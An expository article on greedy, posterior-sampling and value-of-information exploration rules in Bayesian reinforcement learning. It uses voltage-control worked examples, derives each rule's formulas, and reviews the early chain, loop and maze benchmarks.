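# Greedy, sampling and value-of-information exploration in Bayesian reinforcement learning for control

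## Learning to control a system from uncertain value estimates

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent or learner learns to control a system by acting on it and recording the rewards that follow. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the learner keeps a probability distribution over what it does not know, such as the long-run value of an action or the way the system responds, and updates that distribution as data arrive. It still needs a rule for choosing actions. An action may look poor only because the learner has hardly tried it, but trying it again loses reward if the low estimate was right. Three simple rules for handling this trade-off between exploration and exploitation recur in the literature. Greedy selection takes the action with the highest average estimate, posterior sampling takes the action that looks best under a random draw from the distribution, and the value-of-information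 rule adds to each action's estimated value the expected value of the information gained by trying it.

In voltage control, engineers state the voltage at a bus (a junction of the grid) as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.0 is ideal. Sahu and Davis (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Voltage Control under Cyber-Induced Uncertainty*, train a learner to keep several buses between 0.95 and 1.05 by choosing the generators' reference voltages, or set-points. For a simpler example with one bus, suppose the voltage is 0.94 and the controller can either raise the set-point by one step or leave it unchanged.

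### States, actions and values

The voltage level is the *state* $s$ and the change of set-point is the *action* $a$. After each action, the system moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$, and the controller receives a number, the *reward*. Sahu and Davis set the reward at 50 minus 100 for every bus outside the band, which for a single bus means +50 inside and −50 outside. An *episode* is one attempt, which in this example ends when the voltage enters the band. A *policy* assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Together these make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

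Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, and the discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ is the *return*. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 50 two steps away counts as 40.5 now.

The *Q-value* $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

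$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Suppose raising the set-point brings the bus into the band eight times in ten and otherwise leaves it at 0.94. The expected immediate reward is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30, and the future matters only if the attempt fails, so $Q = 30 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times Q$, which gives 36.6. Leaving the set-point alone gives a reward of −50 now and postpones the same choice by a step, so its value is −50 + 0.9 × 36.6 = −17.1. The value of doing nothing therefore includes the value of raising the set-point a step later, and an error in the estimate for raising it passes into the estimate for doing nothing.

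A controller that knew both numbers would not need to explore, because always taking the action with the highest true Q-value is optimal (see the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015). But the controller does not know the eight-in-ten figure and has to learn from its own attempts, so its policy also determines the data it gets.

### Prior, posterior and noise

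Bayesian learning starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before any data are seen. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each candidate value by the probability of the observed data under that value, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the *posterior*.

Take the Q-value of raising the set-point at 0.94, and give it a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 30. Single returns scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of about 30 as well. Now run eight episodes. In six of them the first try succeeds, for a return of 50; in the other two it takes a second try, for a return of −50 + 0.9 × 50 = −5. The average is 36.25. With prior mean $m_0$ and variance $v_0$, noise variance $\sigma^2$, and $n$ returns averaging $\bar y$, the normal update is

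$$v_n = \left(\frac{1}{v_0} + \frac{n}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad m_n = v_n\left(\frac{m_0}{v_0} + \frac{n\bar y}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Both variances are 900 here, so the prior has the same weight as one extra episode with a return of 0. The posterior mean is 290/9, or 32.2, which is about four points below the observed average because of the prior. The posterior variance is 900/9 = 100, so the standard deviation is 10. After 99 episodes, the prior's effect on the mean would be negligible and the standard deviation would be 3.

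The calculation contains two kinds of uncertainty. The standard deviation of 10 reflects a lack of data, or epistemic uncertainty, and shrinks with every episode. The 30 reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data removes, because a set-point change in this system sometimes fails to take effect. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to randomness in the rewards, the transitions and the policy. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, warn that a learner that explores wherever the combined uncertainty is large may end up where outcomes vary widely but there is little to learn. They also distinguish Bayesian from "distributional" reinforcement learning, which models the spread of the returns rather than the uncertainty about their average.

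*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) developed the form of Bayesian value estimation on which much of the later comparison rests. Its learner knows neither the mean return nor the noise level, so for every state-action pair it stores four numbers, $\mu_0$, $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These define a joint distribution, the normal-gamma, over the mean return and the precision of the returns (one divided by their variance). The estimate of the Q-value is $\mu_0$, and its posterior variance is $\beta / (\lambda(\alpha - 1))$. Each observation adds 1 to $\lambda$ and ½ to $\alpha$, which is how the variance comes down.

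A harder problem is that the learner observes only one reward and one next state after each action, whereas the Q-value depends on all the rewards that follow under optimal behaviour. The learner has to estimate the rest of the return from its own estimate for the next state. Dearden and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. "Moment updating" treats the mean and mean square of the estimated return as if they came from real observations. It takes little computation, but the posterior narrows too fast and the learner can settle early on an inferior policy. "Mixture updating" averages over the possible values of the rest of the return, which is more cautious but requires numerical integration.

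Two of their assumptions are open to doubt. They treat returns as normally distributed because sums of many random rewards tend to be, but in the voltage example a return is 50, −5 or −54.5, which a normal distribution fits only crudely. They also treat the Q-values as independent, although they acknowledge that the Bellman equation links them. Evidence that raising the set-point works should immediately change the estimate for leaving it alone, but under the independence assumption that estimate changes only when the controller next leaves the set-point alone.

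In principle, a learner can solve the exploration problem exactly by treating its posterior as part of the state and planning over everything it might learn. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, describe this Bayes-optimal plan as typically intractable, because there are too many combinations of state and posterior to enumerate. Greedy selection, sampling and value of information are tractable substitutes for it.

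### Learning values or learning a model

Bayesian Q-learning is *model-free* because it learns Q-values directly, without estimating the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$. It extends ordinary Q-learning, which stores a single number for each state-action pair and moves it a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards an estimate from the latest transition: $Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')]$.

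A *model-based* learner places its distribution over the dynamics and derives the values from them. Strens (2000) contrasted uncertainty about the parameters of a model with uncertainty about discounted returns. The eight episodes above contain ten tries at raising the set-point, of which eight succeeded. Starting from a uniform prior over the success probability $p$, Bayes' rule gives a posterior with mean 0.75. Each candidate $p$ implies a Q-value through the Bellman equation, here $(100p - 50)/(0.1 + 0.9p)$. The Q-value at the posterior mean is 32.3, while the average Q-value over the whole posterior is 30.5, because low values of $p$ reduce the Q-value more than high values raise it. Many planners use the first figure because it requires solving only one average model.

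It is not settled whether model-based or model-free methods learn faster. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues cite some evidence that model-based methods do better with little data, but add that model-free methods may be more efficient where good policies have a simpler structure than the dynamics. In control work, a model is useful when the rewards change. If the operator narrows the band to 0.97–1.03, a learner with a model can recompute its values, whereas stored Q-values still reflect the old rewards. The labels are not always reliable. Sahu and Davis classify their value-of-information learner as model-based, though it learns a distribution over Q-values.

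### Three quantities called variance

The posterior variance, computed above as 100, measures the learner's remaining uncertainty about one Q-value in one run.

The spread of estimates across states and actions is different from posterior variance. The true values of the two actions at 0.94 are 36.6 and −17.1, so a learner that knew both exactly would have no posterior variance, but its estimates would still be nearly 54 points apart. In the voltage study, Sahu and Davis compare the "variance" of the selection rules by looking at plots of posterior means over the grid of states and actions, so lower variance in their sense does not imply a more certain learner.

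Run-to-run variation is how much a learner's results differ between runs with different random seeds. It can be close to zero even when posterior variance is large. For example, a learner that never tries some action may finish every run with the same policy, while its uncertainty about that action remains at its prior level.

Run-to-run variation also limits how far a comparison between rules can be trusted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings on a simulated running task. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight methods with 20 seeds each on *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots under safety constraints. The 95 per cent confidence interval extended either side of the mean by about 90 per cent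 of its value with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than twenty because the first few runs happened to agree.

Separating two methods of similar quality takes far more runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on training language models, calculates that with a seed-to-seed standard deviation of five percentage points, it takes 16 seeds per method to establish a five-point gain and about 99 to establish a two-point gain. *Position* (2024) states that reliably identifying the best algorithm takes hundreds to thousands of seeds for each task. Dearden and colleagues averaged over ten runs, enough to show a large difference between selection rules but too few to rank close ones.

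### Yardsticks of speed and safety

The simplest measure of speed is *episode length*, the number of steps the learner takes to reach the goal state. Dearden and colleagues used the total reward collected over a fixed number of steps, because a learner that can already recommend a good policy may still be exploring, and so earning much less than that policy would.

*Regret* is the total reward lost over time compared with acting optimally from the start. A related measure, sample complexity, counts the steps on which the learner's policy falls short of the optimum by more than some tolerance. Ma and Lee point out that a low score on one does not imply a low score on the other. For example, with a tolerance of 2 points, a controller that loses 1 point a step for 1,000 steps has a regret of 1,000 and a sample complexity of zero. Another that loses 50 points on each of ten steps and nothing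 afterwards has a regret of 500 and a sample complexity of ten.

Safety has to be measured separately. A *constraint violation* occurs when the system leaves its permitted range during learning, and researchers measure violations in several ways. Tomilin and colleagues integrate the excess over a cost budget across all of training. *CSPO* (2026) measures the fraction of training periods over the limit and the time taken to get back under it, but only after the first 30 per cent of training, so it leaves out the period when a new learner has learned least. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) treats violations during training and violations by the finished policy as separate concerns, as they clearly are for a live power grid.

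Averages and counts can both miss the worst outcome. Tomilin and colleagues class a policy as safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25. A policy that incurs a cost of 20 in every episode would pass, and so would one that incurs 2,000 in one episode out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. Counts can fail in a similar way. Suppose two controllers start with the bus at 0.90. The first swings it to 1.08 and then back to 1.00, while the second raises it through 0.92 and 0.94 to 0.96. The first has the shorter episode, fewer steps outside the band and the higher reward, since the reward formula penalises 1.08 and 0.94 equally. Only the size of the largest excursion shows the first controller's 8 per cent overvoltage, which may destroy equipment.

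Experiments also show that faster learning can come with more safety violations. Tomilin and colleagues examined the training of four constrained methods in detail, none of them Bayesian. P3O, which raises a penalty when violations occur, learned fastest on average but had the highest cumulative violation of the four on seven of eight tasks. On a task that limits a simulated humanoid's walking speed, three of the four methods broke the limit during training, but all four respected it by the end, so final scores alone would not have revealed the violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) firmly rejects having a robot learn quickly by crashing repeatedly, and argues that safety is more than another term in the reward.

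Some definitions of regret stop penalizing an irreversible failure after the step on which it happens. Suppose one wrong action blacks out the network permanently, with a reward of −50 per step whatever the controller does next. Ma and Lee define regret at each step as the optimal value of the *current* state minus the value of the learner's policy there. A blackout starting from 0.94 therefore adds about 537 points to regret at that step (36.6 minus −500) and nothing afterwards, because every policy is equally good in a blacked-out network. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object to definitions of this kind because they count an agent as successful after a mistake it cannot undo. They instead compare total rewards from a common starting state, so the loss keeps growing with every step of the blackout.

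In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Whatever measure of performance is used, no learner can guarantee a good result without outside help or prior knowledge. This includes a Bayesian learner, which has only its prior to guide its first choice.

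## How greedy selection, sampling and value of information choose an action

Greedy selection, posterior sampling and value of perfect information (VPI) all use the posterior distributions over the current state's Q-values to choose an action. Here $m_a$ is the posterior mean of action $a$'s Q-value and $s_a$ is its posterior standard deviation. Dearden and colleagues defined all three rules for Bayesian Q-learning.

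### Greedy selection

The greedy rule takes the action with the highest posterior mean:

$$a_{\text{greedy}} = \arg\max_a m_a$$

Greedy selection does not favour immediate reward over later reward, because the means it compares are estimates of the whole discounted return. But it ignores how uncertain those estimates are, so it picks an action with mean 10 over one with mean 9 whether the learner has tried the second action once or a thousand times. That would be the right choice if the present decision were the last, since the learner could never use what it found out. When many decisions remain, the rule can leave a wrong estimate in place permanently, because the learner collects no more data on an action once its mean falls below another's.

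How much a greedy learner explores therefore depends largely on its prior. If the prior mean for untried actions is higher than the learner's current returns, the learner will try them one after another until the estimates come down. If the prior mean is lower, the learner may never try them.

A common fix is to add random choices. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, call this "dithering" and show how it wastes trials. In their example, each of three actions produces either a success or a failure. The learner has tried actions 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and action 3 only five times, with two successes. If the learner picks at random on a fixed share of its turns, it tries actions 2 and 3 equally often on those turns, although action 2 has practically no chance of being the best and action 3 has a fair chance. Boltzmann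 exploration, which chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{m_a/T}$ for some "temperature" $T$, does little better here. Actions 2 and 3 have similar means (0.40 and 0.43), so it chooses them with similar probability.

### Posterior sampling

A sampling learner draws one value $\tilde q_a$ at random from the posterior of each action and takes the action with the highest draw:

$$\tilde q_a \sim p(q_a \mid \text{data}), \qquad a_{\text{sampling}} = \arg\max_a \tilde q_a$$

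William Thompson proposed the sampling approach in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments, and researchers rediscovered it several times before it became popular in the 2010s. In *Exploration and Inference in Learning from Reinforcement*, a thesis motivated by robot learning, Wyatt (1998) guided exploration with estimates of the probability that an action is optimal. Dearden and colleagues credit Wyatt with Q-value sampling for bandit problems, which have a single state and several actions of unknown average reward. They extended the method to problems with many states.

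The rule has a second description, *probability matching*. The random draws have the same distribution as the learner's beliefs about the true values, so the chance that action $a$ has the highest draw equals the posterior probability that $a$ is the best action. With independent posteriors that probability is

$$P(a \text{ is best}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} p(q_a = x) \prod_{b \neq a} P(q_b < x)\, dx$$

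The learner never has to evaluate the integral, because drawing the values and comparing them produces the right frequencies automatically. In the example from Russo and colleagues, sampling takes actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. For two actions with normal posteriors the integral reduces to

$$P(B \text{ is best}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_B - m_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

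where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading, drawing a plausible *observation* instead of a plausible *average*. The error matters more as data accumulate. Suppose two actions have true values of 10 and 9, and single returns scatter around them with a standard deviation of 4. After a hundred trials of each, the posterior standard deviations are about 0.4, and a learner that draws averages takes the worse action about 4 per cent of the time. A learner that draws single returns would still take it 43 per cent of the time, and more data would barely lower that figure.

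Drawing each action's Q-value independently can make a learner choose actions that it would never choose if it drew a model of the system and derived the Q-values from that. In the voltage example, the Q-value of raising the set-point has mean 32.2 and standard deviation 10 after the eight episodes. Suppose the controller has never tried leaving the set-point alone, so the Q-value of that action still has its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 30. With independent draws, the controller leaves the set-point alone on about 15 per cent of visits, and receives a reward of −50 each time. A controller that instead draws a success probability $p$ and solves the Bellman equation for both actions always raises the set-point, because that is the better action for every $p$ above zero.

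### The value of perfect information

The value of perfect information (VPI) comes from decision analysis. In 1966 Ronald Howard asked how much a decision-maker should pay a clairvoyant to reveal an unknown quantity before a decision. The information is worth the expected improvement in the decision, which can be zero even when the quantity is very uncertain. Dearden and colleagues applied this to exploration, where the unknown quantity is the true Q-value of one action, $q^*_a$, and the decision is which action to take in the current state.

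Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the actions with the highest and second-highest posterior means. Without the clairvoyant's information, the learner takes $a_1$. The information has value only if it makes the learner switch to another action, which can happen in two ways.

*Another action proves better than the current best.* Suppose the clairvoyant reveals the value $q^*_a$ of an action $a$ other than $a_1$. If $q^*_a$ is below $m_{a_1}$, the learner still takes $a_1$ and gains nothing. If it is above, the learner takes $a$ instead and gains $q^*_a - m_{a_1}$.

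*The current best proves worse than the runner-up.* Suppose the clairvoyant reveals the value of $a_1$. If $q^*_{a_1}$ is above $m_{a_2}$, the learner still chooses $a_1$ and gains nothing, even if the value is lower than expected, because it would have received that value anyway. If $q^*_{a_1}$ is below $m_{a_2}$, the learner switches to $a_2$ and gains $m_{a_2} - q^*_{a_1}$.

Together these give the gain function:

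$$\text{Gain}_a(q^*_a) = \begin{cases} q^*_a - m_{a_1} & \text{if } a \neq a_1 \text{ and } q^*_a > m_{a_1} \\ m_{a_2} - q^*_a & \text{if } a = a_1 \text{ and } q^*_a < m_{a_2} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The learner does not know in advance what the clairvoyant would reveal, so it averages the gain over its posterior:

$$\text{VPI}(a) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \text{Gain}_a(x)\, p(q_a = x)\, dx$$

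Exploring also has a cost. Taking $a$ instead of the current best gives up an expected $m_{a_1} - m_a$. The learner should therefore maximise $\text{VPI}(a) - (m_{a_1} - m_a)$, and since $m_{a_1}$ is the same whichever action it considers, this amounts to

$$a_{\text{VPI}} = \arg\max_a \left[\, m_a + \text{VPI}(a) \,\right]$$

For a normal posterior the integral has a simple closed form. Let $d$ be the gap between the action's mean and the mean it has to cross for the learner to switch: $d = m_{a_1} - m_a$ for a rival, and $d = m_{a_1} - m_{a_2}$ for the current best. Measure the gap in standard deviations, $z = d/s_a$. For a rival, substituting $x = m_a + s_a t$ turns the integral into

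$$\text{VPI}(a) = \int_z^\infty (s_a t - d)\,\varphi(t)\,dt = s_a\left[\varphi(z) - z\,\Phi(-z)\right]$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For the current best the integral runs over the lower tail instead, and because the normal distribution is symmetric the result is the same. The bracket equals 0.399 when the means are level, 0.083 at a gap of one standard deviation, 0.0085 at two and 0.0004 at three. An action's VPI therefore grows with its uncertainty and falls very quickly with its distance from the point at which the choice would change.

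Under the normal-gamma posterior of Bayesian Q-learning, each mean follows a Student's t distribution with $\nu = 2\alpha$ degrees of freedom and scale $\tau = \sqrt{\beta/(\lambda\alpha)}$. With $z = d/\tau$, and with $f_\nu$ and $F_\nu$ for the density and cumulative distribution of the standard t, the same calculation gives

$$\text{VPI}(a) = \tau\left[\frac{\nu + z^2}{\nu - 1}\, f_\nu(z) - z\,\bigl(1 - F_\nu(z)\bigr)\right]$$

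The closed form printed in the 1998 paper uses the square of the action's own mean where it should use the gap. This appears to be a misprint, because under the printed formula, adding 100 to every Q-value would change the value of information without changing any decision.

### A worked example

Suppose the value of action A has a normal posterior with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and the value of action B has a normal posterior with mean 9 and standard deviation 4. Greedy selection takes A because its mean is higher. Sampling draws one value from each posterior and takes the action with the higher draw. The difference between the draws (B minus A) has mean −1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1 + 16} = 4.12$, so sampling takes B with probability $\Phi(-0.243)$, or 40 per cent.

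Each action's mean is one point from the value at which the choice would change. That distance is a quarter of a standard deviation for B, so its VPI is 4 × 0.286 = 1.15. It is a full standard deviation for A, so its VPI is 1 × 0.083 = 0.08. Adding each VPI to the action's mean gives scores of 10.15 for B and 10.08 for A, so the VPI rule narrowly selects B.

The table gives the same calculation for two variations, one with the standard deviations swapped and one with B's mean lowered to 2. The last column is a simple uncertainty bonus, the mean plus three standard deviations.

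| Beliefs (mean, standard deviation) | Greedy | Sampling | Mean plus VPI | Mean plus three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 1; B: 9, 4 | A | B on 40% of visits | B (10.15 against 10.08) | B (21 against 13) |
| A: 10, 4; B: 9, 1 | A | B on 40% of visits | A (11.15 against 9.08) | A (22 against 12) |
| A: 10, 1; B: 2, 4 | A | B on 2.6% of visits | A (10.00 against 2.03) | B (14 against 13) |

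Swapping the standard deviations of A and B does not change how often sampling chooses each action, because with the means fixed, the probability that B is best depends only on the sum of the two variances. But the more uncertain action, A, now also has the higher mean, so the learner can explore and exploit at once by taking it. Sampling still chooses B on 40 per cent of visits, even though the learner already knows B's value fairly well.

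Dearden and colleagues make the related criticism that sampling does not account for how much better an action might be. They show two diagrams, each with the value distributions of two actions. In both, the second action has a 0.6 probability of being the better one, but it could be much better in one diagram and only a little better in the other. Sampling explores equally often in both. Suppose the learner knows that action A is worth exactly 10, and action B has a 40 per cent chance of beating it. Sampling tries B on 40 per cent of visits whether the possible margin is 1 point or 100, while the VPI of B is 0.4 in the first case and 40 in the second.

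With B's mean lowered to 2, sampling still tries B about once in 38 visits, losing an expected 8 points each time. The VPI rule does not try B while the beliefs stay roughly the same, because perfect knowledge of B would be worth only 0.03 points at the next decision. If the learner knows A's value exactly, the VPI rule tries a rival only if the rival's mean is no more than about 0.28 of the rival's standard deviation below A's value. For B, that means a mean above 8.9. This condition is surprisingly strict, so the bare VPI score leads to the greedy choice much of the time.

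Whether it is worth continuing to try B depends on how many decisions remain, but sampling chooses in the same way with ten decisions left as with ten million. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, compared sampling and greedy selection with the Gittins index, which solves discounted bandit problems optimally. They used problems with success-or-failure rewards and discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99. Relative to this index, sampling lost 1.3 to 4 per cent of the reward with two actions and 6 to 15 per cent with ten, while greedy selection lost 0.64 to 1.77 per cent with two. Sampling did best at the highest discount factor, where later rewards count for most and exploration has more time to pay off. These problems have a single state and accurate priors, and greedy selection does much worse where one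 unlucky start can rule out a far better action.

### Value of information and uncertainty bonuses

Because the VPI score adds something to each mean, it is easy to take it for one of the many rules that add a bonus for uncertainty. The oldest of these that Dearden and colleagues discuss is interval estimation, which takes the action with the highest upper confidence limit. The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, chooses the action that maximises

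$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average reward so far, $n_a$ the number of times the learner has tried the action and $t$ the number of steps taken. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a Bayesian version that uses an upper quantile of the posterior, and another method, the Bayesian Exploration Bonus, whose bonus shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

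In all of these, the bonus for an action depends on the data about that action (and, for UCB, on the time). VPI also depends on the other actions, because it measures the expected gain from changing the decision. If the learner is uncertain about something that could not affect its choice, VPI is zero, but the bonus can still be positive.

The voltage controller has not tested leaving the set-point alone at 0.94. A bonus of three standard deviations gives that option a score of 0 + 90 = 90, against 32.2 + 30 = 62 for raising the set-point, so the controller would choose to spend a step outside the permitted band. But leaving the set-point alone loses 50 points now, and the best that can follow is 50 points a step later, so its value cannot exceed −5. If the prior included that limit, the VPI would be zero. Even with the crude normal prior, which has no such limit, the VPI is only about 2,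 and the controller raises the set-point.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies an agent that must pay for each observation of a reward. The agent will visit some state-action pairs under any policy. However uncertain it is about the rewards there, it should never pay to observe them, because no answer would change its route. An agent guided by an uncertainty bonus would pay to observe these pairs as readily as any others. The paper instead estimates the value of each observation by comparing an agent that knows the reward with one that does not. Its agent then buys observations in proportion to that value divided by their price.

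An advantage of the UCB bonus is that it eventually becomes large enough for the learner to retry a neglected action, because its logarithm keeps growing while $n_a$ stays fixed. VPI values information only when it could change the next choice, and it depends on the posterior to determine which actions could still be best. If the learner becomes confident too early, as happens with the moment-updating version of Bayesian Q-learning, the VPI of a good action may fall to almost nothing after a few unlucky returns. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge that a learner using VPI may stop trying some actions altogether, which is why their convergence argument covers sampling but not VPI.

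A fixed bonus of three standard deviations, by contrast, can lead the learner to stop trying an action permanently. Suppose single returns have a standard deviation of 4, so that B (mean 2, standard deviation 4) resembles an action tried once and A (mean 10, standard deviation 1) an action tried sixteen times. The rule tries B because its score, the mean plus the bonus, is 14 and A's is 13. If the return is 2, B's standard deviation falls to 2.8 and its score to 10.5. If A's mean stays at 10, the rule then chooses A for roughly 600 trials before trying B again. If B returns 2 again, its score falls to 8.9, below A's mean, and the learner does not return to it.

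### What a single trial teaches

VPI is calculated as if trying an action once revealed its true Q-value, but a real trial yields only one noisy return. VPI is therefore an upper bound on the value of a single trial for the next decision. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimate optimistic and suggest multiplying it by a constant, which they left for later work.

The *knowledge gradient* measures the value of one observation rather than of perfect information. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) defines it as the expected rise in the highest posterior mean after one more measurement. The paper points out that when only one measurement remains, choosing the one with the largest expected rise is optimal by definition. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) recommends the knowledge gradient for laboratory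 work, where each experiment is expensive.

With normal posteriors and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the formula for VPI needs only one alteration. In place of $s_a$ it uses the standard deviation of the *change* that one observation will make to the posterior mean:

$$\tilde s_a = \frac{s_a^2}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

In the worked example with B's mean at 9, if returns scatter by 4 points, $\tilde s_B$ is 2.83 and one trial of B is worth 0.70 instead of 1.15. B's score drops from 10.15 to 9.70. One more trial of A is worth almost nothing because the learner already knows A well, so A's score is 10.00. The learner therefore takes A, and it chose B under VPI only because VPI overestimates how much one trial would teach it.

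A may still be the wrong choice, because the score also has an error in the opposite direction. It counts the gain from better knowledge at only one decision, but the learner may face the same choice many times. Edwards and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the knowledge gradient by a factor for the remaining horizon. For an endless bandit problem with discount factor $\gamma$, the factor is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the values in the example are rewards per step in such a problem, B's score becomes 9 + 9 × 0.70 = 15.3, above A's 10.0.

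The missing factor matters in the three-action example too. Perfect knowledge of action 3 would add an expected 0.017 successes at a single decision, and trying action 3 loses an expected 0.17, so the plain VPI score selects action 1, as greedy selection does. But the information would make up for that loss after 11 further decisions, and a website may make thousands. For B with its mean lowered to 2, this would take about 236 decisions, so ignoring B, as VPI does, is a mistake only in a long task.

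This factor has no simple value in a problem with many states. A bandit learner faces the same choice at every step, but a robot or a grid controller may return to a state in the next second or never, and how often it returns depends on the policy it is still learning. Wyatt's thesis distinguishes the usual trade-off from exploration for future exploitation, which suits cases where engineers use learning to design a controller and care about the reward only once it is in service. The expected loss $m_{a_1} - m_a$ then hardly matters, and the learner should go where the information is most valuable.

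Replacing perfect information with a single observation can also lead to worse choices. Edwards and colleagues prove that the knowledge gradient sometimes chooses a *dominated* action, which has a lower mean than some alternative and is already better known to the learner, so it is worse for both exploitation and exploration. Their proof yields an example with rewards of 0 or 1, in which the learner's beliefs are equivalent to one success in three trials for action 1 and one success in four for action 2. Action 2 is dominated because action 1 has a higher mean (0.33 against 0.25) and less data behind it.

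If the learner tries action 1 and it fails, its mean falls to 0.25, level with action 2. No single result can put action 1 behind, so its knowledge gradient is zero. If the learner tries action 2 and it succeeds, its mean rises to 0.40, which is 0.067 above that of action 1. This happens with probability 0.25, so the knowledge gradient of action 2 is 0.25 × 0.067 = 0.017. At a discount factor of 0.9, the scores are 0.33 for action 1 and 0.25 + 9 × 0.017 = 0.40 for action 2, and the learner takes the inferior action. Using VPI avoids this error here because it is higher for action 1 (0.057) than for action 2 (0.049). Knowing the true success rates could reverse the choice, even though one trial of action 1 could not. The problem does not arise with normally distributed rewards, where a single observation can always be extreme enough to change the order.

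VPI overstates how much the learner finds out from one trial, but this roughly allows for the learner's ability to try again, so neither version is simply more accurate. Both versions evaluate only the next choice in the current state, so they miss information that becomes useful only after several exploratory steps in a row.

### Computing costs

When the learner stores a distribution for each Q-value, all three rules need little computation. Greedy selection compares the stored means, sampling takes one random draw per action, and VPI uses the two highest means and one evaluation of a distribution function per action. Dearden and colleagues report that Bayesian Q-learning takes more computation than ordinary Q-learning, both to update the distributions and to select actions, but argue that in most applications performing an action is a greater burden than computing one. This is true for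 a power grid or a robot, unless the controller has to respond within a few milliseconds.

The differences are larger when the learner keeps a distribution over models. A greedy learner solves one planning problem, for the average model, and a sampling learner also solves one, for the model it has drawn. VPI needs the whole distribution of Q-values. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, a 1999 paper that appeared online in 2013, describe the most direct method. The learner draws $k$ models from the posterior, solves each of them completely, and averages the gains:

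$$\text{VPI}(a) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{Gain}_a\bigl(q_a^{(i)}\bigr)$$

This takes $k$ times as much planning as sampling does. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues consider the method practical because the designer can choose $k$ to fit the available computing time. But a small $k$ is risky when an action's value lies in a small chance of a large improvement. For B, with mean 2 and standard deviation 4, each sampled model has only a 2.3 per cent chance of giving it a value above 10. With 20 models, there is a 63 per cent chance that none of them does, and the learner then estimates the VPI of B as zero.

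## The first tests: chains, loops and mazes

In 1998 Dearden and colleagues compared sampling and VPI with four older exploration methods on three small problems. Each problem has an easy policy with a modest reward and a better policy that takes longer to find, so a learner that stops exploring too soon scores poorly for the rest of the run.

### The three problems

The *chain* is a row of five states. (The text of *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) gives six, but its diagram shows five, and later studies use five.) Action *a* moves the learner one state along with no reward, except in the last state, where the learner stays and receives 10. Action *b* gives a reward of 2 from any state and returns the learner to the first. One time in five, the learner performs the action it did not choose. The best policy is always to choose *a*. The learner then spends 0.8⁴,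 or 41 per cent, of its time in the last state and receives an average reward of 0.2 × 2 + 0.41 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.68 a step. Over 1,000 steps this comes to 3,677, which the paper gives as the optimum. By the same calculation, always choosing *b* yields 1,603 and choosing by coin toss yields 1,312.

The *loop* is deterministic and has two five-step circuits that share a starting state. Always choosing *a* takes the learner round the first circuit, which gives a reward of 1 per round, or 200 per 1,000 steps. Always choosing *b* takes it round the second, which gives 2 per round, or 400 per 1,000 steps. The first circuit is easier to complete because either action moves the learner forward once it is inside. In the second, choosing *a* before completing the circuit sends the learner back to the start without a reward.

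The *maze* has 33 squares and three flags. Since the learner must remember which flags it has picked up, there are 33 × 8 = 264 states. It can try to move in four directions, and one time in ten it slips sideways. When it reaches the goal, it gets one point for each flag it carries and starts again, so a learner that goes straight to the goal gets nothing. The shortest route through all three flags takes 28 steps. Allowing for slips, Strens estimates that the best policy would earn between 1,860 and 1,900 points in 20,000 steps.

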